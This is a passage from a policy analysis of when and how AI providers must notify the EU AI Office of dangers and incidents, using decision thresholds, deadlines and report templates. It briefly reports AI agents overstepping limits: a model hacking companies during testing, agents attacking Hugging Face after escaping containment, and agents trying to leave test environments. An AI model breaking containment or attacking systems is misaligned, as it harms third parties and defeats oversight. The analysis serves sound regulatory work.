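C includes the staff time both sides waste, any damage to the provider if the news leaks, and the loss to customers from needlessly delaying a useful product. L is only the harm that a warning would have prevented. Suppose a false alarm about the hospital case would cost €1 million, the attack would do €100 million of damage, and a warning would have an even chance of stopping it. L is then €50 million and the threshold is about 2%.

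If the AI Office already knows about a danger, another warning prevents nothing and L is close to zero. That is a good reason to make the duty depend on new evidence, as Measure 7.6 of the Code does.

The rule also partly explains the word "might" in the strong-reason clause. If a missed warning would be 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of about 0.1%, so a provider should warn the AI Office about dangers that are very probably not real.

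### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models (2%) have a dangerous flaw that their providers have not noticed. A test detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Since 16 of the 114 flagged models are dangerous, a flagged model has about a 14% probability of being dangerous.

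If a missed warning would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. A probability of 14% is well above that, so the provider should notify. If a missed warning would do only four times as much harm, the threshold is 20%, and the provider should wait for more evidence.

If every provider notifies when the probability of danger is 14%, about six in seven notifications will be false alarms (98 of 114). If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 16 correct warnings prevent as much harm as 320 false alarms would cause, so the policy is worthwhile. If the ratio is only 4 to 1, they prevent as much as 64 would cause, and the policy does more harm than good. The AI Office therefore has to judge a notification by what the provider knew at the time, not by whether the danger turned out to be real.

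The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends heavily on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous before anyone tests them. If the base rate is 0.2%, a positive result means a probability of 1.6%. If it is 10%, the probability is 47%. AI providers have no reliable base rates, but they can often manage without an exact one. The test is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one (80% against 10%). This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and multiplying it by the odds of danger before the test gives the odds afterwards. With a ratio of 8, a positive result passes the 5% threshold if the base rate is above about 0.6%, and the 20% threshold if it is above about 3%. The provider therefore only has to judge whether the base rate is above or below the figure for the threshold in use. It should write down its estimate before it sees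 the result, because afterwards it could always find a base rate low enough to justify not reporting.

The strong-reason clause requires strong evidence for a weak claim, that the risk may materialise. Likewise, the result in this example is fairly strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of danger by eight, yet the danger remains unlikely. A provider can therefore be right that its model is probably safe even if the regulator is also right that the provider had strong reason to warn it.

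### A second signal

If a second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it would flag, on average, 12.8 of the 16 dangerous models and 9.8 of the 98 safe ones. If the provider's model tests positive again, the probability rises to about 57%, which is above both thresholds.

Independence here means that a false positive on one test does not make a false positive on the other more likely for a safe model, and that the same holds for detections of dangerous models. Two tests that share a simulation often fail this condition. Suppose the second test repeats half of the first one's false positives because both use the same badly configured network, and that it confirms 90% of the real detections. It then flags 14.4 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so the probability that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous is only about 23%. If the second test reproduces all of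 the first one's results, the probability stays at 14%.

A provider should look for a second signal that would not be wrong for the same reasons as the first. A capability test and a user account with working attack code are stronger evidence together than two runs of the same test. Two complaints about one user's activity may amount to a single piece of evidence.

The decision rule assumes that the provider has to choose now, but sometimes the provider can wait for the second result. If the second test is negative, the probability falls to about 3.5%, below even the lower threshold, and waiting will have avoided a false alarm.

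At 20 to 1, notifying on the first positive result costs 178C per 1,000 models, which comes from 98 false alarms and four dangerous models that the first test missed. Waiting for two positive results costs about 154C if no harm happens in the meantime, so waiting is slightly better even though 14% is above the threshold. But waiting becomes worse if more than about 9% of the dangerous models that the second test would confirm cause harm before its result arrives. In the hospital case, the attack began four days after the provider found the account, so waiting a month for a second test would have been a serious mistake. Waiting is less risky for a provider that has switched off the feature in question.

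### Over-reporting in drug trials

Regulators in other fields have learned that false alarms can do harm, which is a reason not to set the threshold very low. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and colleagues at the FDA, the US drug regulator, examined the urgent safety reports that sponsors of drug trials must send to the agency. The FDA's cancer and blood-disease office alone received an average of 17,686 such reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 70 every working day. The researchers audited a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. They warned that uninformative reports could make real safety signals harder to detect.

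The FDA's problem seems to have been that sponsors reported more than its rule required, rather than that its threshold was too low. According to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, 54% of the audited reports described reactions that the sponsor had already listed as expected, which the rule did not require sponsors to report urgently. Another 16 reports met the formal criteria but concerned events that sponsors could anticipate. Removing just the expected reactions would have left about 74 reports, of which 22, or 30%, were informative.

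Much of the excess therefore came from repeating what the FDA already knew. The AI Office could avoid much of this repetition by requiring providers to say what is new in each warning, without raising the probability at which they must notify.

The FDA's 2010 rule was supposed to reduce these reports, but their number rose slightly. Jarow and colleagues blamed differences between countries' rules, unclear thresholds for analysing cases together, and the risk of legal liability. A company that fears a lawsuit will go on filing reports even if the regulator asks it to stop. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* describes new guidance that the FDA issued in December 2025. The 2015 audit predates this guidance, so it cannot show whether the guidance has helped.

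### Banks that "cry wolf"

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how fear of punishment can make reports useless. In the model, a bank monitors money transfers and can file a "suspicious activity report" with the government, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transfer that is later prosecuted as money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one.

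The bank cannot be certain that any transfer is innocent. If it doesn't report a harmless-looking transfer, its expected fine is the probability that the transfer is money laundering, times the probability that the government finds out, times the fine. Once that exceeds the cost of filing a report, the bank reports the harmless-looking transfer too. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the government learns as little as if the bank had reported nothing. So as fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to their original level.

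Takáts found American figures that fit this pattern. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines also increased sharply. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though the estimated amount of money laundering stayed roughly constant. In 2005 the government agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not a transaction was suspicious.

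This evidence is suggestive at best, and Takáts called it scattered. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001 changed their priorities. Prosecutions also began to fall before the agency levied its first fines for unfiled reports in 2002, although other authorities had been raising their fines.

Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares the change in the number of reports banks filed after an inspection with the change at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. Pressure from a regulator can therefore produce more useful information, at least when inspectors can look at how a bank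 makes its decisions.

Two features of Takáts's model also fit AI providers badly. First, his banks send hundreds of thousands of reports, whereas only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, so the AI Office could read every warning they sent. Second, a bank in the model can only report or not report, because a short form cannot convey how strong its suspicion is. An AI provider can give a probability, such as 14%, and explain it. If it does so honestly, its weak warnings need not make its strong ones less informative.

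### Over-notification under the GDPR

The GDPR's low threshold for reporting data breaches has also led to unnecessary reports. When the law took effect in May 2018, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received about 500 calls a week on its breach-reporting line. According to Pinsent Masons' *ICO warns over reporting data breaches*, about a third of the incidents callers discussed did not need reporting. Some organisations wanted to be transparent or manage their own risk, and others thought they had to report everything.

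Over the first nine months, the ICO closed 7,771 cases with no further action, equal to 66% of the breaches reported to it, according to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR 72 hour reporting window*. These were not necessarily false alarms, because an organisation may have lost people's data, reported it properly and already done everything the regulator would have asked of it.

The same figures show that the legal threshold by itself does little to determine how much organisations report. The UK received an average of 1,276 notifications a month, compared with 307 in France, 170 in Italy and 94 in Spain, although all four countries applied the same law. British organisations may have reported too much, or organisations elsewhere too little, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

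European institutions now seem inclined to raise the threshold. In October 2026 the EU's member states backed the Commission's proposal to limit the reporting duty to high-risk breaches, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. This is a negotiating position, and talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The data-protection authorities, which receive the reports, support the higher threshold. They argue in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that it would greatly reduce organisations' paperwork without weakening people's protection.

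Their support is good evidence that low-risk reports were of little use to them. It is weaker evidence about AI. A minor data breach has a small L, so the decision rule already gives it a high threshold. L is much larger when a model could help someone shut down hospitals, and few companies would have reason to send a warning about that.

### Silence and delay

Over-reporting is easier to measure than under-reporting, because regulators have no record of reports they never received. Late reports give some idea of how often companies hesitate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya obtained ICO figures showing that organisations had missed the 72-hour deadline for 7,340 of the 21,705 breaches reported since May 2018, about a third. The figures did not show how many had a good excuse. The firm's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported “late” to ICO* (2022) found that late reporting persisted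 more than four years after the law took effect. So the law produced many unnecessary reports as well as many late ones, and moving the threshold would not fix both problems.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It gives evidence that companies use gaps in the rules to avoid reporting. It describes a study of state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key and could read the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Car makers also exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. One denied that certain problems were safety-related and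 later recalled its cars for those same problems.

Voluntary reporting can fail too. The US railway regulator set up a confidential system for near misses, modelled on a successful one in aviation, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Companies can also keep findings to themselves when the law requires a report, as DuPont did with PFOA for two decades.

Wei and Heim conclude that a threshold must not be so low that reports overwhelm the people who read them, and that a vague threshold lets companies avoid reporting. In the cases above, unclear wording seems to have done at least as much damage as a badly chosen level. Under unclear rules, drug companies reported too much because they feared liability, while car makers reported too little.

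### Why a provider's own threshold differs

The decision rule includes everyone's losses, but a provider mainly considers its own. Suppose a missed warning causes a loss of 20C, and the provider bears only a twentieth of it while hospitals and patients bear the rest. If the provider also bears the whole loss from a false alarm, C, both mistakes are equally bad for it. It will therefore notify only when the danger is more likely than not, although the right threshold for society is about 5%.

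The usual remedy is to fine providers that fail to report a danger, and Takáts's model can help set the size of the fine. A provider will notify if the cost of doing so is less than *p* multiplied by the chance that the AI Office later finds out, multiplied by the fine. In the worked example, *p* is 14% after a positive test and about 0.45% after a negative one. To make the provider report positive results but not negative ones, the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery must be between about 7 and 221 times the cost of notifying. If notifying costs €1 million and the AI Office discovers half of all unreported dangers, the fine should be between about €14 million and €443 million.

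That is a wide range, but the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. If the company expected the maximum every time, it would be safer sending a warning even after a reassuring test. Fines can therefore replace silence with defensive filing, and the AI Office would need to know each company's costs to set them exactly. More accurate tests would help, because they widen the range of fines that work.

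Takáts concludes that banks should face lower fines for failing to report a crime when the crime is more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report. The same could apply to a provider whose AI model contributes to a disaster, since investigators would almost certainly examine the provider's test logs.

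A duty to notify that depends on what the provider knows can also discourage testing, because a company that never runs a test cannot get a positive result. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements of how AI companies behave, but Arnold and Llerena raised the same concern about American rules on internal risk assessments. In Takáts's model, the bank pays the fine whether or not it looked at the transfer, so ignorance does not protect it. The Code instead requires signatories to evaluate their models. The AI Office could also presume, as American regulators do, that a provider knows what a careful provider would have found.

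A provider can meet a testing requirement with little effort. If careless testing cut the detection rate in the worked example from 80% to 30%, the test would miss 14 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 4, and the provider could still show that it had run the test. A presumption of knowledge helps only if the AI Office can say what a careful test would have found, which is hard when the methods change every few months. The presumption may also encourage providers to forward every doubtful log entry.

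The simplest remedy for defensive filing is to lower the fines, but this makes silence more attractive again. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, because every unnecessary report makes the others less noticeable. A fee large enough to influence a major AI company would also discourage the early warnings that the AI Office most needs. Requiring the provider to explain its evidence and estimate the probability would also discourage unnecessary reports, with less risk of deterring early warnings, since it takes some work but not much money.

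Takáts's third proposal is a "safe harbour", a period in which a bank that reports well faces no fines. Under a similar arrangement in American aviation, pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which removes their names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But an AI company could abuse such protection by briefly mentioning a serious problem in a routine notice and later claiming immunity. The protection should therefore cover only the act of reporting, and the provider should remain responsible for any wrongdoing.

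It is also hard for one body to both offer this protection and impose penalties. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant for learning from mistakes and one meant for punishing them often need opposite designs, and few systems do both well. The AI Office would receive the warnings and investigate the companies that send them. A separate recipient, as in aviation, might earn more trust, but it would lack the power to act when a warning was urgent. Wei and Heim also doubt that the aviation model suits AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

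### Three designs compared

The AI Office could ask for a full report only when the evidence is strong, or at the first sign of danger. It could also ask for notice in stages, with a short confidential warning when the signal is weak and a full report when it is strong. Wei and Heim suggest a similar phased system for severe AI incidents, in which a company would report soon after discovering the incident and add details as it investigates. The government could then decide early whether to respond. Their proposal covers events that have caused or nearly caused harm, so applying it to test results goes further than they do.

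The worked example, with some further invented assumptions, allows a rough comparison of three designs. In the low-threshold design, the provider sends a full report after one positive test. In the high-threshold design, it does so only after two, and a quarter of the dangers that the second test would confirm cause harm before its result arrives. In staged notice, it sends a short warning after the first positive test and a full report after the second. Suppose that a false short warning is a tenth as burdensome as a false full report, and that a short warning by itself prevents half as much harm as a full report.

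| Design | Notices per 1,000 models | False alarms | Real dangers missed or reported too late | Total cost if L = 20C | Total cost if L = 4C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 114 full reports | 98 | 4 | 178C | 114C |
| High threshold | About 23 full reports | About 10 | About 10 | 218C | 51C |
| Staged notice | 114 short warnings, about 23 full reports | 98 short, about 10 full | 4, plus about 6 with only a short warning in time | 164C | 48C |

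The low threshold works well if a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and badly if it is 4 times as bad, while the reverse is true of the high threshold. Staged notice works best in both cases. This matters because nobody knows how much worse a missed warning is, and providers and regulators would argue about it.

The advantage of staged notice depends on whether the AI Office acts on short warnings. At 20 to 1, staged notice does better than the low threshold only if a short warning prevents at least about 39% of the harm that a full report would. If the Office leaves short warnings unread, staged notice becomes the worst of the three designs at that ratio, because providers send extra notices and the Office still learns of the danger too late. The Office should therefore introduce short warnings only if it has staff who can read them and call the provider back.

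Staged notice also deals with the main cause of "crying wolf" in Takáts's model, which is that a bank's reports all look alike and so lose their value. If a provider can mark a warning as weak, the AI Office can treat it as weak and still take full reports seriously. This works only if providers do not mark everything as weak to be safe, so a provider with strong evidence should not be able to meet its duty with a short warning alone.

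Very early warnings can contain no useful information. The ICO has received notifications from organisations that did not know what had happened, or even whether there had been a breach. According to Pinsent Masons, it told organisations that these notifications were not appropriate. A provider sending a short warning should therefore identify a particular finding and the harm it could lead to. Saying only that its new model is very capable and that it is concerned would not be enough.

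Confidentiality also matters, because providers are more hesitant to notify if a notification could become public. A false alarm could damage the provider's business, and a true one could show criminals which model to try.

### Setting the two thresholds

On the assumptions above, the decision rule puts the threshold for a short warning at about 1% when the cost ratio is 20 to 1 and about 5% when it is 4 to 1, compared with 5% and 20% for a full report. The provider whose single positive test implied a 14% probability should therefore send a short warning at either ratio, even though it was right to hold back the full report at 4 to 1.

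For harms that could kill many people, the calculated threshold can fall far below 1%. A numerical threshold that low is not useful, because no provider can distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.3% using a few dozen test runs. The strength of the new evidence is a better criterion. If a finding is several times more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't, and the AI Office does not already know about it, the provider should send a short warning even if it thinks the danger is improbable.

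Any threshold based on probability has another weakness, which is that the provider estimates the probability itself. A company that wants to stay silent can choose a low base rate and describe its tests as unreliable. Wei and Heim note that some reporting systems avoid such judgements by listing the events that people have to report, although they consider it unclear which approach suits AI. The AI Office could combine the two and publish a short list of findings that always call for a short warning, whatever the provider's estimate:

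- a model passes a risk tier that its Model Report says it has not reached;
- a model gets out of a test environment without permission;
- testers find a reliable way around a safeguard on which the Model Report depends;
- monitoring finds a user with a working means of causing serious harm.

The last item would cover the hospital case, in which the Code may not require the provider to tell the AI Office anything. The list will miss dangers nobody has thought of, so the general threshold would still have to cover those. Near misses may also be very common. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that in healthcare they happen up to 300 times as often as harm. If agents try to leave their test environments every day and monitoring stops them, a separate warning for each attempt would recreate the FDA's problem. The provider could instead report the first case of each kind, and after that only changes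 in how often it happens or how far the agents get.

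## When the clock starts and what to send

The AI Act sets no deadline in days for incident reports. Article 55 requires them "without undue delay", and the preamble repeats the phrase (*Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, ai-act-law.eu). The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for signatories, counted from the day the company "becomes aware" of its model's involvement. The Code does not define awareness, so disputes about late reports will probably be about when the company became aware.

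### Whose knowledge counts

Measure 9.3 refers to what "the Signatories" are aware of, but signatories are companies, so someone's knowledge has to count as the company's. The better reading is that a company is aware once any employee who can understand the information has it, as under the American product rules. If only the chief executive's knowledge counted, a company could put off reporting for weeks by keeping bad news from her. On this reading, a company isn't yet aware when an engineer sees an odd line in a log and can't interpret it, but it becomes aware when a security analyst sees the same line and recognises the company's own agent.

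Signatories also have to look for information about incidents outside the company. In Measure 9.1, Samwald and colleagues have them review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other firms how to report incidents. Because signatories commit to reviewing media reports, one that missed a widely reported story about its own model could hardly claim to have been unaware of the incident.

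It is less clear whether a contractor's knowledge counts. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies, an outside laboratory was running the test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. If the laboratory noticed the break-ins first, Google could argue that its reporting period started later. A provider can avoid this argument by contractually requiring evaluators to notify it the same day.

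### Whether suspicion starts the clock

Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a listed harm, but the deadline runs from when it becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The two wordings are in tension because, in ordinary English, suspecting something does not mean being aware of it.

Suppose that on a Monday a provider's analysts notice that the code used to shut down a hospital resembles code the provider's model wrote, and they think a link is more likely than not. On the Friday of the following week, they find that the two pieces of code match exactly. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure ends on the first Wednesday if it runs from the suspicion, or eleven days later, on a Sunday, if it runs from the match.

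The wording of "aware" favours the later date, but three other considerations favour the earlier one:

- The drafters gave suspected and established links the same deadlines. A deadline for suspected links would be pointless if it never started until the provider had confirmed them.
- The second draft of the Code had signatories report only after confirming their model's involvement. The drafters replaced that with the suspicion test, presumably so that companies would report sooner.
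- Signatories accept in the Code's recitals that its measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

The earlier date therefore seems right. A careful provider should record the day its suspicion becomes reasonably likely and treat that day as day zero.

"Involvement" is also a weaker word than "cause". A provider may know on the first day that an attacker used its model but learn only later whether using it made any difference. Much of the reporting period may have passed by then, so the provider should start preparing the report as soon as it knows the model was involved.

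### How long an internal inquiry may run

The Code has no separate investigation period, and the ten working days that American product rules allow for one would make little sense with a two-day reporting deadline. The required contents of the first report are a better guide to how much a provider may investigate before reporting. That report must cover what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved, but not the root cause. A provider may therefore check whether its model was involved before it reports, but it should not delay the report to find the root cause.

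A workable rule, though not one in the Code, is that this first check should take no longer than the reporting period for the harm in question. For a hospital outage, the provider would have two days to check its suspicion and two more to send the report. Signatories may miss a deadline "in exceptional circumstances", another phrase the drafters did not define. An attack that has disabled the provider's own systems might qualify, but being busy with a product launch should not.

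### The deadlines

| What the provider must send or do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Initial report: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days after awareness |
| Initial report: death | 10 days after awareness |
| Initial report: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days after awareness |
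| Intermediate report, while the incident is unresolved | At least every four weeks after the initial report |
| Final report | Within 60 days of the incident's resolution |
| Classification notice, Article 52(1) | Within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of the provider learning that it will |
| Safety framework | Internal approval within four weeks of the classification notice and at least two weeks before release; AI Office access within five business days of approval |
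| Framework assessment | At least every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds |
| First Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Model Report update | "Within a reasonable amount of time", then AI Office access within five business days of internal approval |
| Routine update for a company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The incident deadlines are in "days", while the framework and Model Report deadlines are in "business days", so weekends presumably count for incidents. The incident deadlines are also the latest a provider may report. A provider that has all the facts on the first day should not wait until the fifteenth, because its general commitment to report without undue delay still applies.

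One event can start several of these periods. If the hospital attack destroys patient records and a patient later dies, the provider faces the 2-day, 5-day and 10-day limits. The simplest approach is to report within 2 days and add the death when the provider learns of it. A provider that isn't sure whether the records are permanently lost should also report within 2 days, because the limit may pass before it is sure.

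### The Hugging Face dates

OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If it became aware on that day, the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach ended on 25 July, a Saturday.

OpenAI met that limit. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received OpenAI's notification. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had already briefed the Commission when it announced its role on 21 July, so the notification probably arrived by that date.

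Whether OpenAI gave notice in time depends on when it became aware. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its account of an attack by an autonomous agent. If that was enough to make OpenAI suspect its own agents, which had been running hacking tests that week, the deadline was 21 July and OpenAI only just met it. If a capable employee had recognised the attack in OpenAI's logs when it ended on 13 July, the deadline would have been 18 July and the notification would have been late. OpenAI's own date is the natural one to use unless evidence emerges that it knew earlier.

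Regnier declined to give details, so it is also unknown whether the first notification contained everything an initial report needs. If it did, and the incident was still unresolved, an intermediate report was due by 18 August. The date of the final report depends on what "resolved" means, which is another gap in the Code. The report was due by 11 September if the incident was resolved when the attack stopped on 13 July, or later if it was resolved only when OpenAI had repaired its containment. The second reading seems better, because the same agents could have attacked again until the containment was repaired.

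### From a test result to a notice

A worrying evaluation result has no deadline of this kind. In the June example, a better test shows that a released model can break into a hospital-sized network, although its Model Report placed it below that level. The schedule below is invented. It counts business days from the first successful run and assumes the company works steadily.

| Business day | Step | Who decides |
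|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tester sees the model take over the simulated network, saves the logs and tells her manager | Tester |
| 1 | The evaluation team rules out leaked answers and help from testers | Head of evaluations |
| 2 | The company compares the result with its Model Report and finds reasonable grounds for an update | Chief risk officer |
| 2 | It restricts the model's access to hacking tools | Head of product |
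| 3–22 | Evaluators repeat the affected parts of the risk assessment | Head of evaluations |
| 23–27 | Risk staff write the update and its log of changes | Chief risk officer |
| 28–32 | The company approves the update | Board risk committee |
| 37 | Last day to give the AI Office access | Chief risk officer |

The AI Office therefore learns of the result more than seven weeks after the tester did, and the company could plausibly argue that it complied with the Code. The 20 days of testing match the minimum the Code suggests for most evaluations. If the finding had instead been the account with attack code, and had undermined the Model Report, the update would have arrived more than six weeks after the hospitals lost their records.

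It could also take longer, because the last five business days start only when the company confirms the update under its own governance procedures. If that requires a committee that meets once a quarter, it could add up to three months. The AI Office could object that this is not a "reasonable amount of time", but the drafters didn't specify how long that is.

A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. In the June example, only the company's knowledge of the model has changed, so the fixed six-month limit might not apply. The company would still have to provide an update because its justification had failed.

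The rule is much stricter when the company itself changes the model. If the company plans to release a version with a new tool that undermines the earlier justification, it must finish the assessment and the update before the release.

A company should write to the AI Office on day 2, and nothing in the Code prevents this. Measure 7.7 provides a precedent by letting a signatory delay a full Model Report or update by up to 15 business days to help it bring a model to market. To do so, the signatory must send an interim report without delay, and the AI Office must consider it to be acting in good faith. An early notice of a dangerous finding could work like this interim report.

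The company should settle in advance who can send that notice. Measure 8.1 makes the executives who own the risk responsible for managing serious incidents, and in its model arrangement these are people such as the head of research or head of product. They know the AI model best but also have the most to lose from a notice. The same arrangement includes an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors risk and is not responsible for research or products. It makes sense to let that person notify the AI Office without anyone else's approval. The head of product could add objections to the notice but not block it.

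### What goes into a report

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the nine items in Measure 9.2 of the Code. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the final report must cover all nine.

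The entries below show what a provider could write two days after the hospital attack. In this example, the provider found the suspicious account on 10 May and the attack began on 14 May.

| Item | Entry in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Began on 14 May, probably before 03:00; still under way |
| 2. Harm and victims | Three hospitals without patient records; ambulances diverted; number of injured patients unknown |
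| 3. Chain of events | A user obtained attack code on 10 May and probably used it on 14 May; first point of entry unknown |
| 4. Model involved | Name and exact version |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Account logs; a code sample from one hospital that closely resembles the model's output |
| 6. The provider's response | Account closed on 14 May; filter for similar requests in place since 15 May |
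| 7. Recommended action by authorities | Warn other hospitals that use the same remote-access software |
| 8. Root cause analysis | To follow: why the model wrote the code instead of refusing |
| 9. Connected patterns, including near misses | To follow: two earlier accounts made similar requests |

Item 6 in this report is also a problem because the provider took four days to close the account after finding it, and the AI Office would certainly ask why.

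TNW reports that Regnier has said companies must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take". The provider should therefore name the safeguard and the date it will be working. An entry such as "we are strengthening our safeguards" would not be precise enough.

Act legal points out that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The provider should therefore state this in the first line, with the date of the previous report, so that an official doesn't mistake an early estimate for the company's final view.

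The template works less well for a warning when no harm has occurred, because items 1 and 2 describe something that has already happened. The provider can replace them with the date of the finding and the harm it could lead to, and keep the rest.

### Stating uncertainty and missing facts

Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", and they must state in the report which required information they do not yet have. For example, a provider could write "Number of injured patients unknown; we have asked the three hospitals and expect an answer by 18 May". An empty field does not meet this requirement, because the reader cannot tell whether the provider has no information, has not looked or is withholding something.

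It helps to keep apart what the provider observed, what it infers and what it has not checked. A short notice of the June result could look like this:

> On 7 June our model took over a simulated hospital-sized network without human help in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval: 11% to 60%). Our March Model Report places it below this level. We have ruled out leaked answers but have not checked whether the simulation is easier than a real network. We know of no misuse. Since 9 June only vetted customers can use the model with hacking tools. We will send the results of 30 more runs by 21 June.

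The notice contains the new fact, the statement it contradicts and a date for the next message. It includes no probability of an attack because the company does not yet have a good basis for estimating it. A company that has an estimate should include it with its assumptions.

Companies may worry that an early plan or forecast will later look like a false statement. The Code's recitals help a little by recognising that information about future developments and business activities is subject to change. That covers a repair that takes longer than planned, but it would not protect a company that described a repair it never intended to make.

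### Recording a decision not to notify

Many warning signs will not require a notice, but the provider will then need to show that it properly considered whether to send one. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the Code. The measure does not mention decisions against notifying, but a decision not to report a possible danger is surely a key one.

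A useful record would contain:

- the finding, the model version, the logs, and the name of the first person to understand the finding, with the date and time;
- each reporting duty the company considered and why it did not apply, with the passage of the Model Report on which the company relied;
- the estimated probability of danger and the base rate behind it;
- who made the decision, who disagreed and what their reasons were;
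- the new facts that would reverse the decision, and a date for reviewing it.

The company should write the record on the day it decides. A justification written after an accident is worth little, because by then the company knows which facts it needs to explain away.

The provider should also stop any automatic deletion of the relevant logs. According to the Code's recitals, evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve. Signatories must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, and their descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. The Code does not clearly set a period for records of decisions. Ten years is the safer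 choice, because a decision record and the evaluation it discusses are of little use without each other.

### Confidentiality and admissions

The AI Office treats information it receives under the Code in accordance with Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so a provider should mark the parts of a notice that would help an attacker, such as working attack code, and ask for a secure channel before sending them.

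Article 78 also doesn't keep the existence of a report secret in practice. The Commission publicly confirmed receiving a notification from OpenAI in July and an incident report in September, but withheld the details of both. A company should prepare a public statement in case journalists learn that it has filed a report.

The rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing also protects companies less than it seems to. The AI Office should not treat filing as a confession, but it can still use the facts in the report to investigate whether the company broke the Act. Act legal compares the rule with data-breach notices, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice. GovAI would go further and test safe harbours, which would give companies some protection in return for early, candid reports.

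### Staff who go to the AI Office themselves

An employee who thinks the company is wrong to stay silent can contact the AI Office directly, and does not have to prove that the danger is real. Measure 8.3 discourages retaliation and suggests that companies tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

The legal protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937), which Article 87 of the Act applies to reports of infringements. In the hospital case, if the company had no duty to report the account with the attack code, its silence may not infringe the Act, and an employee who reported it might have to rely instead on the company's commitment under the Code. The employee's position would be stronger if the silence breached the duty to mitigate systemic risk, but no authority has decided whether it would, so the employee would be wise to get legal advice before reporting.

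An employee's message can also establish when a company became aware of a problem. If a tester writes to the AI Office on 9 June and attaches an email she sent her manager on 7 June, the company cannot easily claim that it learned of the problem in July. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to take internal warnings seriously.

### What the AI Office can do next

A report may lead only to a telephone call, but the AI Office can go further in stages. Under Article 91 it can require documents and information. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model or have the provider withdraw it from the market.

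Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, and separately for ignoring an information request or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The amount depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, so a provider that realises it has missed a deadline should report at once.

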